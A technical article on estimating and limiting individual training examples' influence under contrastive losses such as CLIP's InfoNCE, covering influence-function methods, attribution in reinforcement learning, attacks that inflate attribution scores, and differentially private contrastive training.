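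Two models with the same accuracy can still differ in many ways, so the match is informative only if accuracy depends on which data the researchers removed. They tried removing random pairs, pairs that ECIF rated as valuable, and pairs it rated as harmful. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained and adjusted models in per cent.

| Data removed | Aircraft: retrained / adjusted | Food101: retrained / adjusted | Flowers102: retrained / adjusted |
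|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.07 / 22.77 | 84.93 / 84.87 | 68.16 / 68.53 |
| Valuable | 22.93 / 22.73 | 84.80 / 84.86 | 68.23 / 68.26 |
| Harmful | 23.50 / 23.02 | 84.83 / 84.90 | 68.00 / 68.30 |

On Food101, the three retrained models are within 0.13 percentage points of one another, less than the variation between random seeds in the first row (0.17). The adjustment for removing harmful data would have matched the model retrained without valuable data almost as well as it matched the model retrained without harmful data. On Flowers102, retraining without "valuable" data gave a slightly better model than retraining without "harmful" data. The three removals are in the expected order in both columns only for the aircraft photographs.

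According to the online summary, models trained on all the data were less accurate than the retrained models on all four datasets, with an accuracy of 83.85 per cent on Food101. Retraining after deleting a random tenth of the data raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.2 points. On three of the four datasets, this helped more than deleting the supposedly harmful data, so most of the gain can't come from ECIF's choice of data. Random deletion shouldn't normally help, so the original models may have differed from the retrained ones in some other way.

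Other experiments provide better evidence. When the researchers deleted the Food101 pairs scored as most valuable, up to 30 per cent of the data, and retrained several times, accuracy fell steadily from 84.7 to 84.1 per cent. Deleting a random 30 per cent raised accuracy. The scores therefore carry some information about value, but the effect is only about half a percentage point.

Another test used data with some of the labels shuffled. Eight of the ten pairs that ECIF rated most suspicious had shuffled labels, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 attempts if a fifth of the labels were wrong. But a mismatched pair usually has a high loss in its own term, so a method that ignored the negative part might have found the same pairs.

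A direct test of ECIF would compare predicted with actual changes for many separate removals, as Deng and colleagues did for VIF. It should include pairs that act mainly as hard negatives, and compare ECIF with and without its negative term. Near-equal accuracy after one large deletion can't show whether that term helps.

### How TRAK handles CLIP

*TRAK* (2023) introduced an attribution method that scales better than computing a full Hessian. The method replaces the network with a linear approximation around its trained parameters, projects each example's gradient onto a much smaller set of random directions, and applies the influence formula for logistic regression. It then averages the results over several trained models to reduce the effect of random variation between training runs.

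For CLIP, the method treats the loss as two classification problems, matching an image to the captions in its batch and a caption to the images. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the correct match in the two directions, the output it attributes is

f = log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] + log[p₂/(1 − p₂)]

Other items in the batch affect these probabilities, so the calculation takes some account of negatives. But the gradient it assigns to a training pair comes only from that pair's own two matching problems. TRAK therefore leaves out the pair's influence as a wrong answer in other pairs' matching problems, which ECIF adds.

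It still worked well in a retraining test. The researchers trained CLIP models on MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs, and chose 100 image–caption pairs from the validation data. For each pair, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest scores, less than 0.5 per cent of the data, and trained ten new models. The similarity between the target image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space lowered the similarity by only 0.11, and removing the examples chosen by TracIn, a simpler gradient method, had no significant effect.

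The highest-scoring examples weren't always the obvious ones. For a photograph of giraffes whose caption didn't mention giraffes, the most helpful training examples had "a couple of animals" in their captions, and their images often showed other species. Another target's nearest neighbour in embedding space, a picture of a polar bear, had a negative score, meaning it made the association harder to learn.

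This success is consistent with the calculation that own-term estimates miss up to half of the total effect. The test looked for the examples that most helped to bring one image and one caption together, and much of that help should come from attraction within similar pairs. Finding the top 400 also requires only a roughly correct order at the top of the list, not accurate values for every example. Removing the most helpful examples doesn't test the part of the effect that own-term estimates miss, but a search for examples that pushed an image away from a caption would.

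In ECIF's experiments, by contrast, TRAK seems to perform poorly. After each method was used to remove the most harmful tenth of Food101, accuracy was 77.3 per cent for TRAK, 78.3 for a classical influence function and 84.9 for ECIF. Xie and colleagues attribute the poor results to the other methods' reliance on losses with a separate term for each example. But ECIF's figure comes from a model whose parameters were adjusted rather than retrained, and the other figures probably do too. Deleting a random tenth of the data and retraining did no harm, so a drop of six points is more likely to come from a badly scaled parameter adjustment than from deleting the wrong examples. Retraining after each method's deletions would show which of the two is responsible.

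### Minima, scale and groups

The derivation of VIF and the error bound for ECIF both assume a convex loss with a single minimum that training reaches. Deep networks violate this assumption because their losses have many minima. Retraining can end at a different minimum, and training usually stops before reaching any. The Hessian may also have no inverse, or one that turns small gradients into very large parameter changes. ECIF adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss, which helps with both problems but also changes the estimate.

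Influence functions give only rough estimates for deep networks, even when the loss is decomposable. *TRAK* compares several methods with datamodels, which estimate each example's effect by training many models on random subsets of the data. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation was 0.26 for *TRAK* with 100 models, 0.03 for a classical influence function and zero for TracIn. An incorrect attribution for CLIP may therefore not be due to the coupling.

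Model size alone is less of an obstacle than VIF's small experiments suggest. *Explaining undesirable model behavior*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes how researchers in 2023 used compact approximations of the curvature to apply influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The usual training loss for language models has a separate term for each document, so this work didn't have to deal with coupling. Deng and colleagues suggest using the same approximations with VIF. ECIF already uses a related method that compresses gradients before comparing them. Neither approach removes the need to know which examples shared a batch, and ECIF takes each pair's batch and position as input.

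Poisons add a further difficulty because they usually come in groups. Suppose ten near-identical poisoned captions each take 8 per cent of the probability in an image's row. Removing any one of them lowers the row's loss by 0.083, so ten separate removals add up to 0.83. ECIF's first-order estimate for the group is 0.80. Removing all ten together lowers the loss by −log(0.2), or 1.61, almost twice as much. Measuring the removals one at a time understates each poison's importance because the other nine remain as wrong answers.

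VIF can avoid this error by setting all ten entries of the presence vector to zero at once and computing the loss difference for the whole group, but it would still take only one step with the original curvature. When the task is to estimate an average, the predicted movement is too small by exactly the share of the data removed, so it is 50 per cent too small after removing half the data. The error from taking one step has no such simple formula in a deep network, so an investigator would have to measure it by retraining without the group.

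## Attribution when an example's batch partners are random

Using ECIF, which separates an image–caption pair's positive and negative effects, requires knowing which other pairs were in the same batch. Most training runs draw batches at random, so "the influence of this pair" could mean its effect in the batches that actually occurred, its average effect over all possible batches, or the effect of deleting it and drawing new batches. These three quantities can differ, even in sign.

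### A small case

This example uses the three pairs from the first section and a fourth that resembles none of them. Image 1 has scaled similarities of 2, 1, 0 and 0 to the four captions. Each batch contains pair 1 and two of the other three pairs. The pull on image 1 towards its own caption is 1 − p₁₁, which is 0.335 if pair 2 is in the batch and 0.213 if it isn't. The table shows how removing pair 2 or pair 3 changes that pull.

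| Situation | Remove pair 2 | Remove pair 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The batch was 1, 2, 3 | −0.216 | −0.066 |
| The batch was 1, 2, 4 | −0.216 | 0 |
| The batch was 1, 3, 4 | 0 | −0.094 |
| Average over the three batches | −0.144 | −0.053 |
| Delete the pair and draw new batches | −0.081 | +0.041 |

In the first four rows the removed pair is not replaced, while in the last row another pair takes its place. Removing pair 3, an easy negative, puts the harder pair 2 in every batch, so the pull on image 1 gets stronger instead of weaker. Deleting a pair and redrawing the batches in effect compares that pair with its likely replacement. With a decomposable loss, every entry would be zero.

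To find out whether a caption damaged a particular model, an investigator needs to know the caption's effect in the batches that model was trained on. A developer deciding whether to drop a data source before the next training run instead needs to know the effect of deleting the source and redrawing the batches.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, draw a similar line between questions about one model and questions about a training method. Let f be the outcome of a run and f̂ a prediction made from the dataset alone. The average squared error is

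E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f)

A better method can shrink only the first term. The variance comes from the random starting parameters and the random order of the data, and with a coupled loss it also comes from the random choice of batch partners. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing all the random choices, so that the question is about one specific model.

Fixing the random seed isn't enough to measure the effect of deleting an example in the batches that occurred. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that even a tiny change in the size of the dataset can shift the step at which each example appears. With a coupled loss, that shift also changes which examples share a batch. If the program deletes an example and closes the gap in the list, an example moves into the preceding batch at every later batch boundary. The program has to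 leave the deleted example's place empty to keep the other examples in their original batches.

### Following the training run step by step

TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up an example's contributions each time training uses it:

TracIn(z) = Σ η ∇f(θₜ) · ∇ℓ(θₜ; z)

The sum runs over the steps t whose batch contained z, and f is the loss on a test example. A positive score means z helped lower the test loss. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that the ideal version assumes batches of one example, so that the whole change at each step is due to that example. Since training one example at a time is too slow, the practical version divides each batch's update among its examples using their separate gradients. Neither version works for InfoNCE, because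 a pair alone in a batch has no wrong answers and so its loss is always zero, while in a larger batch no separate gradient contains all of a pair's effect.

A natural replacement for ∇ℓ(θₜ; z) is the batch gradient with z included minus the batch gradient with z removed. This is VIF's subtraction, applied to one batch at a time. Each example in the batch needs its own subtraction, although the program can reuse the embeddings.

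TracIn also ignores what later steps do to an example's contribution. Unrolled differentiation follows the contribution to the end of training. If rₜ is the estimated change in the parameters at step t due to removing the example, then

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) rₜ + η gₜ

Here I is the identity matrix, Hₜ is the curvature of the batch's loss, and gₜ is the example's share of the batch gradient, which is zero when the example isn't in the batch. In a one-parameter model with ηH = 0.1, each step shrinks the earlier change by a tenth, so 12 per cent remains after 20 steps. For a coupled loss, Hₜ is still the second derivative of the whole batch's loss, but gₜ needs a new definition, which the subtraction above can supply.

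*MAGIC* calculates this kind of derivative exactly by working backwards through the entire training run. Each training example has a weight that multiplies its own loss, and the method finds how the outcome responds to every weight. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1 per cent subsets of CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data. Each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes a method intended to handle many test examples at once.

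These tests used losses with a separate term for each example. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which introduced the underlying algorithm, also applies it to CLIP. The paper states that weighting each pair's own loss is incorrect there, because this omits the cross terms, and it redefines the weighted loss. One could do this by multiplying a pair's own term and its exponentials in the other rows by the same weight, so that a weight of zero removes the pair completely.

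Attribution can still be inaccurate when the batch partners are known. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, study the effect of removing an example from a single training step, and note that replaying the training log accounts for batch composition. A larger error came from assuming plain gradient descent when the model had trained with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step using past gradients. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation with actual retraining from 0.43 to 0.83 for GPT-2 at one learning rate. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate tested, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. Their formula still uses a separate gradient for each example, so even a perfect log wouldn't make it correct for InfoNCE.

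### Dividing a joint effect

Suppose pairs 1 and 2 form a batch of two. Each pair alone has a loss of zero, and together they have a loss of 0.627. Removing either pair lowers the loss by 0.627, so leave-one-out attributes the whole loss to each pair. These attributions sum to 1.253, twice the batch's loss.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a joint result among the members of a group. It averages what each member adds when the members join one at a time, over every possible order. Pair 1 adds nothing if it joins first and 0.627 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.313, and pair 2 gets the same. Redundant examples, by contrast, get too little credit from leave-one-out. If either of two copies of a poison is enough to plant a backdoor, leave-one-out gives each copy zero, while the Shapley value gives each copy half the credit.

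For the original batch of three, the loss divides as follows.

| Pair | Own term | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.408 | 0.801 | 0.414 |
| 2 | 0.408 | 0.801 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 0.240 | 0.428 | 0.227 |
| Total | 1.055 | 2.030 | 1.055 |

The Shapley values happen to be close to the own terms, but this doesn't hold for gradients. For the parameter that raises caption 3's similarity to every image, any two of the pairs produce a slope of exactly zero, and all three together produce −0.033. The own terms are +0.090, +0.090 and −0.213. Leave-one-out gives each pair −0.033, and the Shapley value gives each −0.011. Leave-one-out correctly predicts what deleting one pair would do at this step. The Shapley value divides credit or blame among the pairs and doesn't predict the effect of deleting any one of them.

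Calculating Shapley values for a whole training run would normally require retraining on a great many subsets. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* avoids this by dividing up each step separately. It asks how much the loss on a validation example would have changed if only a subset S of the actual batch had contributed to the update, then adds each example's values over all the steps. For a small step size, the change is about

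U(S) = −η Σ(z in S) ∇ℓ_val · ∇ℓ(z)

Each example adds the same amount whatever order the examples are added in, so its Shapley value is its own term in this sum. This is the TracIn score, apart from the sign. A more accurate version adds (η²/2)·gᵢᵀH Σⱼgⱼ, where gᵢ is example i's gradient and H is the curvature of the validation loss. This extra term reduces the credit of an example that has many near-copies in the batch.

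With enough memory, the simpler version ran as fast as ordinary GPT-2 training. It gave negative values to about 16 per cent of the Pile, an already filtered text collection, and training without those texts converged faster.

Both versions assume that the update is a sum of separate gradients. With InfoNCE, leaving one pair out changes the gradients of the others, so U(S) no longer splits into a sum. U(S) is still well defined, because we can compute the batch loss on any subset, but a batch of 32 has more than four billion subsets, so the calculation would require sampling. SigLIP's sigmoid loss is easier to handle because each of its terms involves at most two pairs. If the factor 1/B stays fixed, a pair's share is its own term plus half of every term it shares with another pair. This follows from the formulas, but nobody seems to have tested it.

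The problem might go unnoticed with existing software. To save time, the method obtains each example's gradient from quantities already computed for the whole batch's loss. Run unchanged on InfoNCE, it would still produce numbers that add up to the batch gradient, but they would measure how much of the gradient passes through a pair's own embeddings and omit how the pair changes the gradients for other embeddings.

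### Predicting a range of outcomes

At CLIP's scale, two given image-text pairs have about a one in 400 chance of sharing a batch during 30 epochs, so in nearly every run neither serves as a negative for the other. Averaged over runs, their effect on each other as negatives would be tiny, although it is zero in most runs and perhaps noticeable in a few.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose distributional training data attribution, which predicts how removing an example changes the distribution of outcomes. It treats the starting parameters and the choice of batches as random. An example's influence can then be the change in the outcome's average or variance, or the Wasserstein distance between the distributions with and without the example, which measures how far one would have to move to become the other. The method trains several models, uses unrolled differentiation to estimate how each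 would change without the example, and compares the two sets of results.

In a small regression problem, the example whose removal changed the distribution most had a modest effect on the average, but removing it made the predictions much more uncertain. Removing a different example moved the average most. In a test on the strength of concrete, retraining gave results closer to the method's predictions than to the original models' results.

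Mlodozeniec and colleagues also removed 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 to improve an image classifier. They chose the images using either one run's scores or the average scores of ten runs with different seeds. Both methods raised accuracy, and averaging raised it more overall. Averaging also cancels errors in the individual scores, so this result doesn't prove that the average is the better target.

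Another experiment helps explain why influence estimates often fail leave-one-out tests. In single runs, predicted and actual outcomes were nearly uncorrelated, because removing one example made much less difference than changing the seed. When the researchers averaged over many seeds, the two agreed closely. A poor match with one retraining run is therefore weak evidence against an estimate.

The framework suits random partners, but its formulas and experiments use a separate loss for each example. It could probably be extended to losses that depend on the whole batch. Training on random batches approximately follows the average of the batch loss over all possible batches, which is a fixed function of the dataset and the batch size. VIF's subtraction could compare this average with and without an example, at the same batch size, to estimate the effect of deleting the example and redrawing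 the batches. This is an inference from the two methods, not a published result.

### Attribution in online reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an example can also change the data the model generates later. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this complication by studying one round at a time. In each round, the model collects records and then trains on them. The paper scores each record by the dot product of its training gradient with the gradient of a target, such as the expected reward.

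They worked with PPO, an algorithm that estimates advantages using a second, learned model. Each record stores its advantage, and the score treats that number as fixed. The most harmful records often had badly wrong advantages, such as a positive one for a poor move. With harmful records discarded, training needed 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds to match standard training. When the researchers trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to produce less toxic text, discarding harmful records cut the running time to about a quarter.

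Hu and colleagues leave GRPO to future work and expect their method to carry over if per-sample gradients are "well-defined". That condition is the difficulty. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) sets out, GRPO replaces PPO's learned model with the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose one completion out of four succeeds. Leaving aside the division by length, its gradient has a weight of 0.433 in the update. Now remove one of the failures:

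- If the stored advantages stay fixed, the success keeps its weight of 0.433.
- If the program recalculates the advantages for the remaining three, the weight rises to 0.471.
- If the model writes a replacement that succeeds a quarter of the time, the weight falls to 0.387 on average.

A score that holds the group baseline fixed therefore misses a change whose direction depends on whether a new completion fills the gap.

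*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends attribution across rounds. It estimates the effect of removing one use of a record from one batch, and follows that effect through later updates and through the data that the altered model would generate. Some records that looked harmful in the short term turned out to be helpful in the long run. The predicted effects of removing data correlated only weakly with the actual effects, though more strongly than TracIn's predictions did. The correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.06 for TracIn, in a simulated four-legged robot task, and 0.22, compared with 0.14, in a second task.

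Including the effect on later data hardly changed the scores, but the test covered only two rounds. This effect might matter more for a poisoned phrase, because the model could start to write the phrase in its own training text. *RL-IF* also covers only PPO, and its formula has no term for recalculating other records' advantages. A more practical obstacle for language models, according to *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025), is that obtaining rewards and gradients requires generating completions, which takes considerable computation.

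### Inflating an attribution score

AI developers may one day use attribution scores to decide how much to pay for data, which would give suppliers a reason to manipulate the scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) imagine a developer who, for every validation example, pays a fixed amount for each of the 100 most influential training examples. A dishonest supplier can make only small changes to real data and can't see the developer's dataset or the scores.

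In the Shadow Attack, the supplier trains stand-in models on similar data and adjusts its examples to get high attribution scores on those models. In the Outlier Attack, the supplier only queries the developer's earlier model and alters each example until the model becomes less confident of the correct answer. The Outlier Attack works because attribution methods tend to rate unusual examples as influential. The table gives the supplier's share of the payments as a multiple of its share for unaltered data.

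| Data and model | Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, logistic regression | Influence function | 4.6 | 6.4 |
| Digits, small neural network | Data Shapley | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| MNIST digits, convolutional network | TRAK | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Shakespeare, NanoGPT | TRAK | not tested | 2.6 |

In the first row, a supplier of about 1 per cent of the data increased its share of the payments from 0.98 to 6.31 per cent. Random changes of the same size left the share at 0.97 per cent. The attack on Data Shapley shows that a fair rule for dividing credit doesn't prevent manipulation.

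None of these tests used a contrastive, ranking or group-normalised loss. The closest case is ResNet-18, which normally includes batch normalisation. What follows is therefore inference. A supplier paid by leave-one-out scores could submit pairs that matter only together and be paid twice for their joint effect, as with the two pairs that each received 0.627. Shapley values would prevent this double payment.

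A supplier might also affect competitors' scores. Xinhe Wang and colleagues prove that in a dataset of n examples, altering one changes the scores of the others by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Their proof assumes a separate loss for each example, but under InfoNCE an altered caption can also directly change the gradients of competitors' examples in its batch. Random batches should keep this effect small, but hard-negative mining could repeatedly group the same competitors' examples together.

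## Limiting one record's effect on a coupled gradient

Attribution methods estimate a record's effect after training. A developer can also limit that effect during training by shortening large gradients and adding random noise at every step. This gives a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, but the standard method needs a loss with a separate term for each record. Three published methods adapt it to contrastive losses, and they differ greatly in how much the noise obscures the learning signal.

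### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the distribution of trained models only slightly. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models. The probabilities come from the randomness of training. At ε = 0.1, one record can make an outcome at most 11 per cent more likely. At ε = 1 it can multiply the outcome's probability by at most 2.7, and at ε = 10 by at most 22,000. The second number, δ, is a small allowance for exceptions, usually less than one divided by the number of records.

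Noise can hide one record's contribution to a sum if the noise is large compared with the sum's sensitivity, the most that one record can change it. The standard method, DP-SGD, controls the sensitivity of each training step as follows:

1. It includes each record in the batch at random, with a small fixed probability.
2. It computes each example's gradient and clips it, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a chosen length C to exactly that length.
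3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry of the sum.
4. It updates the parameters with the noisy sum.

A separate calculation works out ε and δ from σ, the sampling probability and the number of steps.

With a decomposable loss, adding a record adds one gradient, clipped to norm at most C, to the sum and doesn't change the others. The sensitivity is therefore C for any batch size. The sum over 1,000 examples can have a norm of up to 1,000C, while the noise stays proportional to C, so large batches help private training a lot.

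### Why clipping each example fails

Adding a pair to an InfoNCE batch changes every denominator, so it changes every other example's gradient before clipping. In the first section's batch of three, suppose each unit increase in a parameter raises image 1's scaled similarity to caption 2 by one and lowers its scaled similarity to caption 3 by four. Without pair 3, the slope of image 1's loss term is +0.269. With pair 3, it is 0.245 − 4 × 0.090, or −0.115. If C is 0.1, clipping turns these into +0.1 and −0.1. Image 1's clipped gradient has changed by 2C, the most it can change, and pair 3 also adds its own gradient to the sum.

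In the worst case, this happens to all B examples already in the batch, and the new one adds up to C. The sensitivity bound is then (2B + 1)C instead of C. The norm of the summed gradient is at most BC, which is just under half of this bound at any practical batch size. Noise scaled to the bound therefore grows about as fast as the largest possible signal, so a larger batch hardly helps.

The protection also depends on what counts as one record. *Secure Metric Learning via Differential Pairwise Privacy* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2020) studies data in which each entry records whether two patients have the same disease. Anyone who knows that Alice and Jim have the same disease, and that Bob and Jim do, can infer that Alice and Bob do too. To hide the entry about Alice and Bob, the noise must also cover the entries that imply it. The methods for contrastive models treat one true pair, such as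 an image and its caption, as one record. The stated ε applies to one such pair, so a person who contributed fifty photographs gets much weaker protection, and an attacker who contributes fifty poisoned pairs is limited much less.

### Clipping the whole batch

*Safeguarding Data in Multimodal AI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DP-CLIP, which computes the contrastive gradient of the whole batch and clips it once, to a length of at most C. Adding a record can therefore change the clipped gradient by at most 2C, however many loss terms the record affects. But the gradient for the whole batch is also limited to length C, and this limit stays the same when the batch size doubles, whereas the maximum length of the summed gradient doubles in DP-SGD with a decomposable loss.

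They still reported good results after further training a pretrained CLIP model on labelled images, with captions made from the class names. At ε = 1, accuracy on photographs of house numbers was 90.3 per cent, compared with 93.8 without privacy and 24.9 before the extra training. On German traffic signs, it rose from 27.6 to 88.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, it reached 94.7 per cent, the same as a leading private classifier with a decomposable loss, though the pretrained model already scored 88.3. The privacy figures don't include the privacy lost by trying different settings on the private data, and neither do those for some of the rival methods.

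These tests were easy for DP-CLIP. The model had already learned most of what it needed from public data, and the batches held only 16 to 128 pairs, so capping the signal did little harm. When Kong and colleagues clipped the whole batch gradient while training from scratch on CIFAR-10, the loss barely changed with large batches and was erratic with small ones.

### Clipping pairwise similarities

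Kong and colleagues' own method, Logit-DP, uses the fact that the InfoNCE gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of pairwise similarities. It clips each similarity's gradient to length C, then applies the softmax weights and adds up the results. Their theorem bounds the effect of adding one pair to make a batch of n:

sensitivity ≤ (G₁ + G₂ + (n − 1)L) · C

G₁ is the total size of the weights in the new pair's own row, and G₂ is the total size of the weights on the new caption in all other rows. Adding the pair also changes those other rows' weights on the existing captions, and L is the largest total change in any one of those rows.

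For InfoNCE, let p be the softmax probability on the new caption. The new row's weights have a total size of 2(1 − p). The other rows together put a weight of (n − 1)p on the new caption, and each has to take a probability of p away from its existing captions. The sum is

2(1 − p) + (n − 1)p + (n − 1)p = 2[1 + (n − 2)p]

Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so p is largest when the new caption has a similarity of 1 and every other caption has −1. That gives p = e²/(e² + n − 1), and the bound becomes

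2[1 + (n − 2)e²/(e² + n − 1)] · C

The constant is 15.9 for a batch of 128, and it approaches 2(1 + e²), or 16.8, as the batch size n grows. It levels off because the number of affected rows grows in proportion to n while the largest possible p shrinks roughly as 1/n.

The proof contains a small error. It uses the same p for the new pair's own row, where the new caption is the right answer, and for the other rows, where it is a wrong one, although these probabilities can differ. Bounding each separately raises the constant for a batch of 128 from 15.86 to 15.96 and leaves the limit unchanged.

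Kong and colleagues tested Logit-DP by training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 5 and then classifying each test image by its three nearest neighbours. They describe its performance as close to a non-private model's. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over ten runs. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Method | Small network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-DP | 17.3 | 20.2 |
| Clipping the whole batch | 17.4 | 16.9 |
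| No privacy | 21.2 | 27.8 |

Logit-DP helped the larger network but not the smaller one. The non-private models were also very weak. The small network's embeddings had only eight dimensions, and the ResNet trained for two passes over the data. In a second test, the frozen small network was used to sort CIFAR-100 images into 20 categories. Logit-DP scored 16.9 per cent and the non-private model 16.7, in a single run each. Scoring close to such weak models is little evidence of how much accuracy a good model would lose with Logit-DP.

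### What a low temperature does to the constant

Kong and colleagues' loss has no temperature, which is the same as setting τ to 1. CLIP starts at 0.07 and other models go lower. Dividing the similarities by τ lets them range from −1/τ to 1/τ, so e² in the bound becomes e^(2/τ):

2[1 + (n − 2)e^(2/τ)/(e^(2/τ) + n − 1)]

The loss also gains a factor of 1/τ, but this multiplies the signal and the noise equally. The next table gives values of the constant calculated from the formula in the proof, not taken from a published result.

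| Temperature | Batch of 128 | Batch of 1,024 | Limit for very large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9 | 16.7 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 77.8 | 105.6 | 111 |
| 0.1 | 254 | 2,046 | 970 million |
| 0.07 | 254 | 2,046 | 5 trillion |

At temperatures of 0.1 and below, the constant is almost exactly 2(n − 1) for any batch of practical size. It still has a limit, but the limit only matters for batches far larger than anyone uses. Clipping each example's gradient gives constants of 255 and 2,047 for the same two batches. The two clip lengths apply to different gradients, so the constants aren't strictly comparable, but both grow in proportion to batch size.

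This growth isn't just an artefact of a loose bound. At a temperature of 0.01, a new caption that beats every other caption by only 0.1 in raw similarity gets 99.4 per cent of the probability in a batch of 128. If one caption did this in every row, almost all of each row's weight would move to it, and the row's gradient could change by nearly 2C. No ordinary caption would match every image so well, but differential privacy has to cover even records nobody would expect.

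Training at a temperature of 1 would keep the constant small, because no caption could then have more than 5.5 per cent of the probability in a batch of 128. But that limit also applies to the correct caption, so even a perfect model couldn't lower its loss below 2.90, compared with 4.85 for random guessing. In batches of 1,000, as in the ResNet test, the limit is 0.7 per cent, which may be one reason why even the non-private models did so badly.

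SigLIP's sigmoid loss also has this problem. Adding a pair changes the existing weights only through the factor 1/B, but it also adds 2n − 1 terms. Each can have a weight of up to 1 before scaling, so clipping the similarity gradients would give a bound of (2n − 1)C.

### Comparing only within small groups

*Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) changes which examples are compared as well as how gradients are clipped. Its method, DP-GCL, randomly assigns each image-caption pair in the batch to one of K groups and uses only the other captions in an image's group as its negatives. It computes an InfoNCE gradient for each group, clips each gradient to a maximum length of C, sums them and adds noise.

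Local negatives and separate clipping are both necessary. If each group's gradient were clipped separately but the whole batch still served as negatives, a new pair could change all K clipped gradients by 2C each, so the bound would be 2KC. If negatives were local but the whole batch's gradient were clipped once, the bound would be 2C, but the clipped gradient could be at most C long, as in DP-CLIP. With both changes, a new pair affects only its own group's gradient, so the bound is 2C and the sum of the clipped gradients can be up to KC long.

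The following table applies the formulas to a batch of 8,192 pairs and 512 groups, the sizes that Kecen Li and colleagues used for images and text. It compares the longest possible sum with the sensitivity bound, which determines the noise.

| Method | Longest possible sum | Sensitivity bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD, decomposable loss | 8,192C | C | 8,192 |
| Clipping each example, InfoNCE | 8,192C | 16,385C | 0.5 |
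| DP-CLIP | C | 2C | 0.5 |
| Separate clipping, shared negatives | 512C | 1,024C | 0.5 |
| DP-GCL | 512C | 2C | 256 |
| Logit-DP, temperature 1 | 16,384C | 16.8C | about 980 |
| Logit-DP, temperature 0.01 | 16,384C | 16,382C | 1 |

In theory, Logit-DP does better than DP-GCL at a temperature of 1. However, its maximum adds up pulls and pushes as if they all pointed the same way, and in practice they partly cancel. Group gradients can also cancel, so neither method should come close to its ratio. DP-GCL's advantage is that its bound doesn't depend on the temperature.

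The groups must not depend on the data. If similar pairs were grouped together to supply harder negatives, adding one pair could move others between groups and break the bound. DP-GCL draws each pair's group independently, so adding a pair doesn't move any others. Batch normalisation would also break the bound by mixing examples inside the network, and it is left out by both Kong and colleagues and Kecen Li and colleagues.

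Increasing the number of groups, K, shrinks the noise in the average update in proportion to 1/K, but it also leaves fewer negatives in each group, which causes an error that grows in proportion to √K. Kecen Li and colleagues prove a convergence bound with one term for each effect, and it suggests using more groups when there is more noise. The constant in the second term contains e^(2/τ), the same factor that spoils Logit-DP's bound. At a temperature of 0.01 this factor is about 10⁸⁷, so the bound is useful only for showing trends. Here the factor affects the convergence bound but not the privacy guarantee.

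They tested the methods on four image collections and four sets of images with descriptions, at ε = 1 and ε = 10. DP-GCL beat DP-CLIP by an average of 5.6 percentage points in classification and 20.0 in retrieval (finding the right description for an image, or the right image for a description). The table gives some of the results at ε = 10, in per cent. The classification columns use nearest neighbours, and the retrieval columns show how often the right description was among the top ten.

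| Method | CIFAR-10, classification | EuroSAT, classification | PEDES, retrieval | Fashion, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the private data | 24.5 | 33.4 | 15.5 | 3.5 |
| Clipping each example | 28.5 | 36.1 | 14.2 | 3.5 |
| Logit-DP | 25.3 | 34.3 | 16.4 | 3.5 |
| DP-CLIP | 28.9 | 38.2 | 18.5 | 3.6 |
| DP-GCL | 39.5 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 26.3 |
| No privacy | 59.4 | 89.2 | 87.9 | 51.9 |

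EuroSAT contains satellite images, and PEDES contains pictures of pedestrians. The retrieval gains vary widely around their average, from 4.8 points to 47.4 on PEDES. The gains are unlikely to come from a poor choice of stopping point for the older methods, because the researchers reported those methods' best test score from any point in training. Privacy still reduced DP-GCL's accuracy a great deal on most datasets. When the researchers trained on ImageNet and tested on other collections, DP-GCL also fell slightly behind DP-CLIP and Logit-DP in one case, medical image classification at ε = 1.

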